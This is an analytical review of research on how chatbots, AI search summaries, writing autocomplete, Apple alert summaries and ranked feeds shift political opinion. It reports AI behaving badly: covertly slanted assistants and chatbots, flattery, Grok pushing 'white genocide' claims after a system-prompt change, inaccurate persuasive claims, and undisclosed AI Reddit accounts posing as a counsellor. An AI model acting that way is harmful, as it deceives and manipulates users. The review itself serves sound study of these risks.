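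Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model. The rest discussed travel, to control for the effects of using a chatbot or answering the questions twice. The researchers instructed the models to discuss and not to persuade.

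On average, opinions moved in similar directions after the chatbot conversations and after the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for questions on both American politics and chatbots, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some much more than others.

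The results did not match on polarisation. Deliberation had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but talking to a chatbot left it about the same. People's answers also spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

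The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary conversations. It is weaker evidence that the models argue well, because a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving them bad reasons. The polls also become outdated, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. They advise against training models to match the polls. That advice would be sensible even if the polls were new, because a model could learn the right direction for 65 proposals without learning how to treat its users.

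### A failure outside these tests

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X, including one about a baseball player's pay. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and have staff monitor the chatbot's replies around the clock.

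No test before the model's launch could have caught the change, because it was made to the instructions and not the model. Grok 4 later scored 96% for even-handedness, but that score would not protect against another such change. Users noticed this one within hours because it was clumsy. An instruction to slightly favor one side on tariffs would have been much harder to spot, and finding it would take regular tests of the chatbot as the public uses it.

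Even regular tests of a developer's own chatbot would miss the products that other businesses build on its models. Strauss and colleagues warned that those products may lack many of the protections in the developer's own app, and that hardly any published research looks at whether the businesses add them back.

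## Generated text in search results, on phones and in news feeds

In mid-2025, more people saw generated text in search results than used a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, in which an average of 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches and 34% had used a generative AI system in the past week. The search figure is approximate, because 29% of French respondents reported seeing one of these answers although Google had not yet launched its summaries in France. Some may have used another search engine, and others may have mistaken an ordinary result for a generated one.

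Google's AI Overviews, which are generated summaries of search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Google's AI Mode, which answers the whole search with generated text, had more than 1 billion. The Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) found that in February 2026, 60% of American adults, and 72% of those under 30, said they read AI summaries at the top of search results. In a July 2025 Verasight poll, 28% of Americans said they would turn the summaries off for some searches, and 22% said they would for all.

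People who distrust chatbots can avoid them, but an AI summary that appears automatically is harder to avoid. Companies' choices about these summaries therefore affect people who never decided to use AI.

Generated text reaches a reader in four steps. A system takes in material (input), determines what to keep or add (selection) and puts the result somewhere on the screen (display). The reader then believes it, checks it or ignores it (response). Faults can occur at any of the first three steps, and fixing one may not fix the others.

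### Summaries above search results

When someone searches for raw milk, a language model picks out a few points from a set of web pages, and the search engine shows them above the links to those pages. The reader can open the pages to check the points or read no further.

A third of people who had seen AI-generated answers in search results told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. They probably overestimated how often they clicked. When the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, people clicked a link inside a Google summary on about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

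Psychologists would expect a summary at the top of the page to have extra influence because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information people receive. Someone who first reads that raw milk helps digestion may give less weight to a later headline about bacteria in the milk.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed each of 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. They randomly varied whether the page also had an AI summary, whether it was at the top or in the middle, and whether it covered only benefits or only harms. Participants then reported their attitudes to the topic,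 their intentions and their policy views on six-point scales.

The researchers had the model write each summary using only the twelve results, so its readers got no facts that the control group lacked. The summaries just made some facts more prominent. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the summaries moved people towards the stance they took.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
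|---|---|---|
| **Any summary, compared with none** | | |
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| **Summary at the top, compared with the middle** | | |
| Attitude to the topic | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Views on policy | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

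An effect of 0.25 would move a person from the middle of the group to above 60% of it, which is a lot for a hundred words that repeat what is already on the page. The margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the effect on attitudes is very unlikely to be zero but could be half the estimate.

The results for intentions and policy are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Xu and colleagues report that summaries affected all three outcomes when the two kinds were tested together, but the summaries of benefits alone had no significant effect on what people planned to do or which rules they supported. The difference between the two kinds was not significant for any outcome, so the study doesn't show that warnings persuade better than summaries of benefits.

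The summary's position on the page mattered less than its presence. Judging from the figures, a summary at the top moved attitudes by about 0.33 standard deviations and one in the middle by about 0.19. A search engine that moved its summaries from the top of the page to the middle would keep more than half of their influence. Anchoring may explain part of the effect, but the choice of what to include in the summary seems to matter more.

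The experiment had no group that saw a balanced summary, so it can't show how much influence would remain if a company removed the slant. It also had no group that saw the same text with a human author's name on it. Search engines showed boxed extracts from web pages for years before they generated summaries, and a one-sided extract might have had the same effect.

Xu and colleagues also found that summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and that people who trusted AI were generally easier to persuade. These findings are less certain than the main result because the researchers tested many such combinations and asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, which could have changed their answers. If the pattern is real, the summaries have the most influence on people who are least able to recognize a bad one.

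Search has also changed since the experiment. In July 2026, Google's chief executive described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The experiment's mock page had a single fixed summary with ordinary results around it, whereas a person who continues into AI Mode may see much more generated text and fewer competing headlines.

### Text suggested while people write

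Email programs and word processors now suggest how a sentence might continue. A model selects a likely continuation based on what the writer has typed so far, and the program displays it in grey after the cursor. The writer can press a key to accept it or keep typing. Unlike the reader of a summary, the writer may end up presenting the model's argument as their own.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether this changes opinions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those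 who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, and when it disagreed, 30% did.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) first had 1,485 people write about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided, another got suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and a third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without help. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the attitudes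 of people with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those of the unaided group. If the standard deviation on that scale were one point, a plausible but assumed figure, the effect would be about twice as large as in 2023.

The assistant also influenced people more than the list did, which is evidence that its suggestions did more than give people new information. But this does not show that writing was the cause, because the two groups also saw the arguments at different times. A list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears just as the writer is looking for something to say.

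In the abstract of their preprint, the researchers attributed part of the influence to people incorporating the assistant's views into their own writing. In the published abstract, they say only that making the biased information easier to recall doesn't fully explain the effect, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The change seems right, because attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's position than average, which makes their shift more striking.

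The second experiment had 1,097 participants and measured their attitudes weeks beforehand. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and those without one did not. Some participants received a warning about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither warning helped.

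The study was too small to show that warnings are useless. If it split its participants evenly among four groups, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.17 standard deviations, though the earlier survey would narrow it. A warning that removed a quarter of the effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, a company could not cite these results as evidence that a label would solve the problem.

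### False alerts on phones

A phone notification has much less room for a summary than a search results page. Apple's feature condensed several alerts from an app into a line or two and displayed the result on the locked screen beside the app's icon, so it looked as if the news organisation had written it.

The false BBC alert shown to iPhone users in December 2024 said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The previous month, a summary of New York Times alerts said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In January 2025, another BBC summary named the winner of the world darts championship before the final had begun.

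As the mistake about the warrant shows, a summary this short may drop the few words that distinguish a warrant from an arrest. The reader has no reason to open the article, because the summary already seems to contain the news.

The BBC complained in December. Apple first said it would make clearer which alerts were summaries, then in mid-January suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It also put its remaining summaries in italics. It brought the news summaries back later in 2025, with a warning that they might change the meaning of a headline.

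This is one of the better cases for the claim that companies release first and check later. A test with a few thousand real headlines would have been cheap, and journalists could have checked the results within days. But Apple may have run such a test and decided that the error rate was acceptable. The public examples are screenshots that people happened to share, so they don't show how common the errors were, how many people believed them, or whether they had a lasting effect on opinion. A false report that someone is dead or under arrest is also easier to correct than a steady slant. Apple later added a warning. Similar warnings about bias did not help in the writing experiments, although a warning about errors may work better.

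### Errors in answers about the news

Chatbots and other assistants also answer direct questions about the news. The largest audit of these answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU worked with the BBC and other broadcasters in 18 countries to put common news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to DW (2025).

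AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The 45% includes some answers that were right but credited the wrong article, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Crediting the wrong article harms the publisher and makes checking harder, but doesn't necessarily mislead the reader.

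Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% on average, and Gemini accounted for roughly four in ten of the answers with significant problems. A gap that wide between products on sale at the same time suggests that much of the problem was avoidable. It doesn't show whether Google's competitors did more safety research, had better engineering or had different arrangements with publishers.

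The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because assistants compete with them for audiences. The journalists were not told which assistant wrote each answer, which prevented favouritism among the four, but they still knew they were judging AI. The audit also had no human-written answers for comparison. Newspapers make mistakes too, so it is hard to say how much worse off the reader is without knowing how often the same judges would have found fault with a human's answer.

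The assistants seem to be improving. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of answers. The EBU and BBC warn against comparing the overall results directly because the later audit covered many more publishers, but they did find improvements. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies several times, so the 45% figure may be well out of date.

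Improving the models won't necessarily improve the material they draw on. According to beSpacific, Mowafak Allaham put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to the same four assistants and reported in May 2026 that about 16% of the sources they cited were AI-generated. Generated text is hard to identify reliably. A detector that caught all of it but wrongly flagged one human-written page in twenty would turn a true share of 12% into 16%. Even at 12%, many readers who check a source would find AI-generated text. Such a page can be accurate, but it is poor evidence that the assistant's answer was right.

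### How many people get news this way

The share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Use is higher among the youngest adults, at 17%, and among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who also tend to be more interested in news. The people most exposed to errors in chatbots' answers therefore often have the most other news to check those answers against.

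People who get news from AI chatbots seem to check the original sources more often than a widely quoted figure suggests. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* states that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news while "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". In the Reuters Institute's data, the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including the 91% who don't use chatbots for news, although the quotation reads as if it were a share of users. Among those who do use chatbots for news, about four in nine say they regularly click through. The record of actual clicks on search summaries suggests the real share is much lower.

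The Reuters Institute found that for some searches about breaking news, Google shows original reporting instead of AI Overviews. The summaries do appear for background questions about the same events. This limit is sensible, since a model is most likely to make mistakes when the facts are only minutes old. It also shows that a company can limit a product to the uses it handles well without withdrawing it.

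### Generated posts and ranked feeds

AI can be involved in a social media feed in two ways. A model may have written a post, or a ranking system may have selected it. The ranking system predicts which of thousands of available posts the user will respond to and shows those first. This can change opinions even if people wrote every post in the feed.

The closest thing to a field experiment on generated posts is a University of Zurich study that many people think should never have happened. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments, without the community's knowledge, in a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. In one version, the researchers used a second model to infer the reader's age, sex and politics from earlier posts.

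According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Members of that Reddit community mark comments that change their view, so the researchers could count successes without a survey. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

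The draft is weak evidence about ordinary feeds. The experiment randomized which version of the AI replied, but not whether a person or an AI did, so the human comments may have differed in other ways. The readers had also asked for arguments against their own views, which very few people do while scrolling. The experiment does show that AI accounts could take part in a busy forum for months without its members noticing.

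The evidence on ranking is much better. In Science in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues described a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. Moving the posts down made users feel warmer toward the other party, and moving them up made users feel colder, in each case by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. There was no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

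Two points is a small effect, equal to 0.1 standard deviations if we assume that answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. But unlike the others, this experiment compares the existing product with a less harmful version, so it can link an effect on opinion to missing safety work. X could have built the same filter, and its users would probably have felt slightly less hostile. Whether X should have built it is harder to answer, because a company that demotes posts that show contempt for democracy has to decide what counts as contempt, and many users would not trust it to do that.

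In another experiment, in 2020, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and found no significant change in polarisation. People have often cited this result as proof that ranking has little effect on political attitudes.

An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, published in Nature in 2026, gives a reason to doubt that reading. In 2023 they randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Users who switched the other way did not shift back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after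 the ranking stopped.

So a study that only switches ranking off can find no effect even where ranking has already changed what people think. This complicates any company's plan to release a product, watch for harm and withdraw it if necessary, because removing the ranking did not undo its effect, at least within seven weeks. However, the result comes from one platform in one year, and neither switching ranking on nor switching it off significantly changed people's party affiliation or their hostility to the other side.

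### How slanted are the real products?

The search and writing experiments have a weakness as evidence about products on sale, because the researchers told their models to take a side. As far as anyone knows, Google does not tell its search engine to do that. The experiments show what slanted text can do, but the effect of a real product depends on how slanted its text is.

Jakesch and colleagues could not reliably slant the model's suggestions with a single hidden instruction. When participants argued strongly for the opposite view, the suggestions began to follow them, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant has no such instructions and would tend to continue the argument the writer has already started. This would probably strengthen existing opinions more often than it changed them, an effect that a test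 for political balance could miss.

Commercial models have some slant of their own. In 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, people saw nearly all of the models as leaning left, and even Democrats tended to agree. These ratings measure readers' perceptions, which can differ from any fair standard, and they cover chatbots' answers rather than search summaries. A search summary draws on retrieved pages, so its slant may depend more on those pages than on the model.

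Because so many people see these summaries, a slant too small for most studies to detect could decide a close vote, but only if it consistently favoured one side. If the summaries favoured different sides in different searches, much of the effect on the vote total would cancel out, though individual readers would still have been misled.

A neutral summary may also make people's opinions better informed, because someone who would otherwise have read only the first headline gets several points at once. The experiments with slanted text could not have found this benefit, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether search engines should have summaries at all, though a better one for deciding how carefully a company should check them.

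### How long the effects last

Both main experiments measured attitudes almost immediately after exposure. The median participant finished the whole search study, including the questions, in four and a half minutes. The second writing experiment measured people's views weeks before the task but not weeks after it, and Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift persists or whether repeated exposure adds to it.

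The importance of these findings could depend heavily on how quickly the effect fades and how often people see such summaries. Suppose that a summary shifts someone's views by 0.25 standard deviations and that half of the effect disappears each week. A person who looks up raw milk once a year would be back to their earlier views within about two months. If the effects simply added up, a person who saw a similar summary every week would settle at 0.5 standard deviations just after each search and 0.25 just before the next. They probably would not add up fully, because an argument loses force with repetition. Still, a single short experiment can overstate the effect on an occasional reader and understate it for a frequent one.

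Effects could also last because of what people do next, as they did on X, where users kept the accounts they had begun to follow. Someone who posts an essay containing an assistant's argument may defend that argument later, and other people will read it, whereas reading a summary and closing the page does nothing to prolong the effect.

Outsiders could measure much of this without the companies' help. They could adapt the browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used to reorder posts on X so that it hides or rewrites search summaries for a random group of users. Participants would search as usual for a few months, with a survey before and another some weeks after the extension stopped. This would test real summaries with the slant they actually have. It would miss people who search on their phones, where browser extensions are less common, but it would be much closer to everyday use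 than a mock page about raw milk.

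## Chatbots and political persuasion

Unlike a search summary or a writing assistant, a chatbot can answer a person's objections as they arise. Experiments since 2025 leave little doubt that chatbots can change people's political views when instructed to persuade them in a conversation devoted to politics. A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect is much smaller in ordinary use.

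### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of the subject, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in Science in December 2025. In conversations with British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for two to ten turns. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still receive their basic payment.

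The study had 42,357 different participants, but its size is often reported misleadingly. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) and a commentary in Nature by Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), both give nearly 77,000. The exact figure, 76,977, is the sum of the participants in three experiments, and many people took part in more than one. The overlap hardly affects the main results, because each experiment assigned participants to chatbots at random. But some participants had already encountered a persuasive chatbot in an earlier experiment and may have been more wary the next time.

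The researchers tested several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. The table gives the average gain from each, in points on the 100-point scale. The chatbots typically moved opinions by 7 to 10 points without these methods.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
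| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers built the second model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a chatbot to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no significant difference to its persuasiveness.

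According to the study's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by 27%. On average, using post-training to pick replies made the open models about 32% more persuasive and the commercial ones only about 6%. The 6% figure is more relevant to the chatbots most people use, although the 32% figure matters for anyone who wants to build a propaganda tool from a free model.

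OpenAI's post-training seems to have done more than any of these methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two differed only in post-training. They would expect a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change was responsible, and there is no sign that the company meant to make the model more persuasive. An ordinary update can apparently change a chatbot's persuasiveness considerably, and a company that doesn't test for this may not notice. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework less than three weeks after the date of the March version.

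Personal information helped much less than many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to have used personal data to target voters. Knowing a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view never added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

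Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, which moved them 6.9 points. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues was larger, so it was better able to detect a difference of that size. It also found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

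### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Some chatbots told stories, others appealed to the person's moral values, and others began by listening at length. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked better than any of these, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and starting by listening both did worse than the bare instruction.

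The instructions that led to more factual claims also tended to change more minds, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that each claim adds 0.3 points, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. Instructions to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the structure of its argument.

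The extra claims were less reliable. A language model with web access checked all 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated that way, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, this version was more persuasive than its predecessor in these conversations but less accurate by about 13 percentage points.

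The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot that tries to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

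Training the open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive they were. A company's safety work could therefore make its chatbot more truthful while leaving its influence on opinion intact. Whether that would be good enough depends on whether the objection is to chatbots changing people's minds at all or only to their doing so with false information.

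Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

### Voters in three countries

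People may hold their views on a candidate more firmly than their views on an unfamiliar policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this around three national elections. They randomly assigned the chatbot a candidate to support and instructed it to be respectful and factual. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it.

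The table compares people whose chatbot supported one candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival. The last column gives the percentage-point difference in the share who said they would vote for the first candidate. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of Americans, and Scientific American gives the approximate numbers for Canada and Poland.

| Election | Participants | What else the researchers varied | Difference in stated vote |
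|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Focus on policy or personality | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | With or without facts | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | Without facts, personal tailoring or specific detail | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard chatbot, which used facts. All the figures overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because the comparison group talked to a chatbot that argued for the other side. In the American experiment, support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

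Even those effects are larger than the usual estimate for political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point. About a third of the American effect on attitudes to the candidates remained a month later. The effects were probably smaller in the United States because most voters already knew a lot about Trump. In Massachusetts, attitudes to a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than ten points on a 100-point scale when a chatbot discussed it with voters.

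Using facts also made the chatbots more persuasive here, but less consistently than in the British study. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points when the chatbot could use facts and by 2.5 when it couldn't. In Poland, preventing the chatbot from using facts made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right.

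Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and the researchers measured voting intentions rather than votes. Vargiu and Nai also point out that people in a real campaign can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. It is therefore unclear how much a chatbot would persuade people who didn't have to discuss politics with it.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for the study reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, write code and talk aloud. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 active users into groups.

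For eight weeks from August 5, 2026, 1,422 people had a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), whether they supported or opposed it. The chatbot could bring up the policy at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes.

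The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, much as in the earlier experiments. The researchers chose universal basic income because they expected that views on it would be easy to change and that everyday conversations would offer many chances to bring it up.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
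|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | about 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hypothetical vote was on paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month. By either measure, a single open conversation had at least ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. The effect of the hidden arguments was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned to test for a shift in one direction, and its confidence interval just touches zero. Weekly surveys found no significant shift at any point and no sign that the effect grew over time.

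The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people had heard the hidden arguments days or weeks before the survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations after a month, which is still about four times the effect of the hidden arguments. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

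### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Most of the planned persuasion never happened. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the group given the slanted chatbot to encounter universal basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to every version of the chatbot, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only 3.4% of conversations.

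The average of 0.034 therefore includes many people who never saw an argument. If the hidden instructions had no effect on the 40% who never met the topic, the average effect $d$ on the other 60% follows from

$$0.60 \times d + 0.40 \times 0 = 0.034$$

which gives about 0.057 standard deviations. The researchers' own estimate is 0.068, because they counted only people with whom the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, which excludes neutral mentions of the policy. Its interval runs from 0 to 0.136. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.36 from an open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap.

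The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words in sentences about universal basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that information-rich conversations persuade best. More exposure of this kind may not have changed people's views much either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people predicted to give the most had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but their views did not move any further.

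A side experiment before the main one is more worrying. For about a week in July 2026, the researchers randomly gave participants a chatbot with hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media with it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was still 0.101 three weeks later, but by nine weeks it was about 0.03 and no longer significant. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment, but it had about 2,900 respondents, and the first result is far too large to put down to chance.

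The side experiment suggests that a hidden slant works best on subjects people raise themselves. Velez and colleagues argue that political conversations are rare, and cite Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of these conversations concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

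The share of people who discuss an election with a chatbot can be much larger than the share of conversations about one. If people had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each of the 80 had a 0.51% chance of concerning an election, about a third of them would discuss one at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because many of these conversations come from the same politically interested people. Their minds are also usually harder to change.

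Velez and colleagues also argue that users would punish a company for manipulation. People in the slanted group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by about 0.12 standard deviations. These differences seem too small to deter a determined company. The slanted group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others and sent about as many messages. However, the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment couldn't show whether unpaid users would have left.

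### How far the result applies

The experiment covers one issue on one platform, with paid users. Some of these limits probably made the hidden effect larger. Views on universal basic income are less settled than those on abortion or Donald Trump, and the payments and suggested topics created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would.

Other limits may have led the study to understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and changed only the system prompt. A company could also use post-training, choose slanted sources for the chatbot's web searches, or slant its answers on every political subject instead of one. Participants had known the chatbot for only four weeks, whereas many people have used ChatGPT for years. They had also agreed, on a consent form, that they might encounter persuasive information.

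The sample was also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited signed up, and participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters generally. The experiment is still the best evidence on everyday use, because it randomly assigned the slant and let people choose what to talk about. Its results make it unlikely that an occasional hidden remark has a large effect, but they are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives slanted answers whenever someone asks about politics.

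### Small effects and a billion users

People who worry about AI's influence often argue that small effects add up. If a billion people use chatbots and 1% of them change their minds, that is ten million people. Whether those changes of mind matter depends on several conditions that the calculation leaves out.

As with search summaries, the shifts in opinion add up only if most of them go the same way. The chatbot in the field experiment argued against universal basic income with its supporters and for it with its opponents, so its effects would largely have cancelled out in a vote. Flattery is similarly weak as a way to swing an election because it pushes people further towards the views they already hold, although it could still leave the public more divided. The argument from scale is strongest when a single company gives all its users the same slant, which one line in a system prompt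 can do, as with Grok's remarks about South Africa.

Voters see advertisements from both sides, and each campaign can answer the other's. A campaign can't easily answer an argument made in a private chatbot conversation that it doesn't know about. But people also use competing chatbots, talk to their friends and read the news, and some of this will counter any one company's slant.

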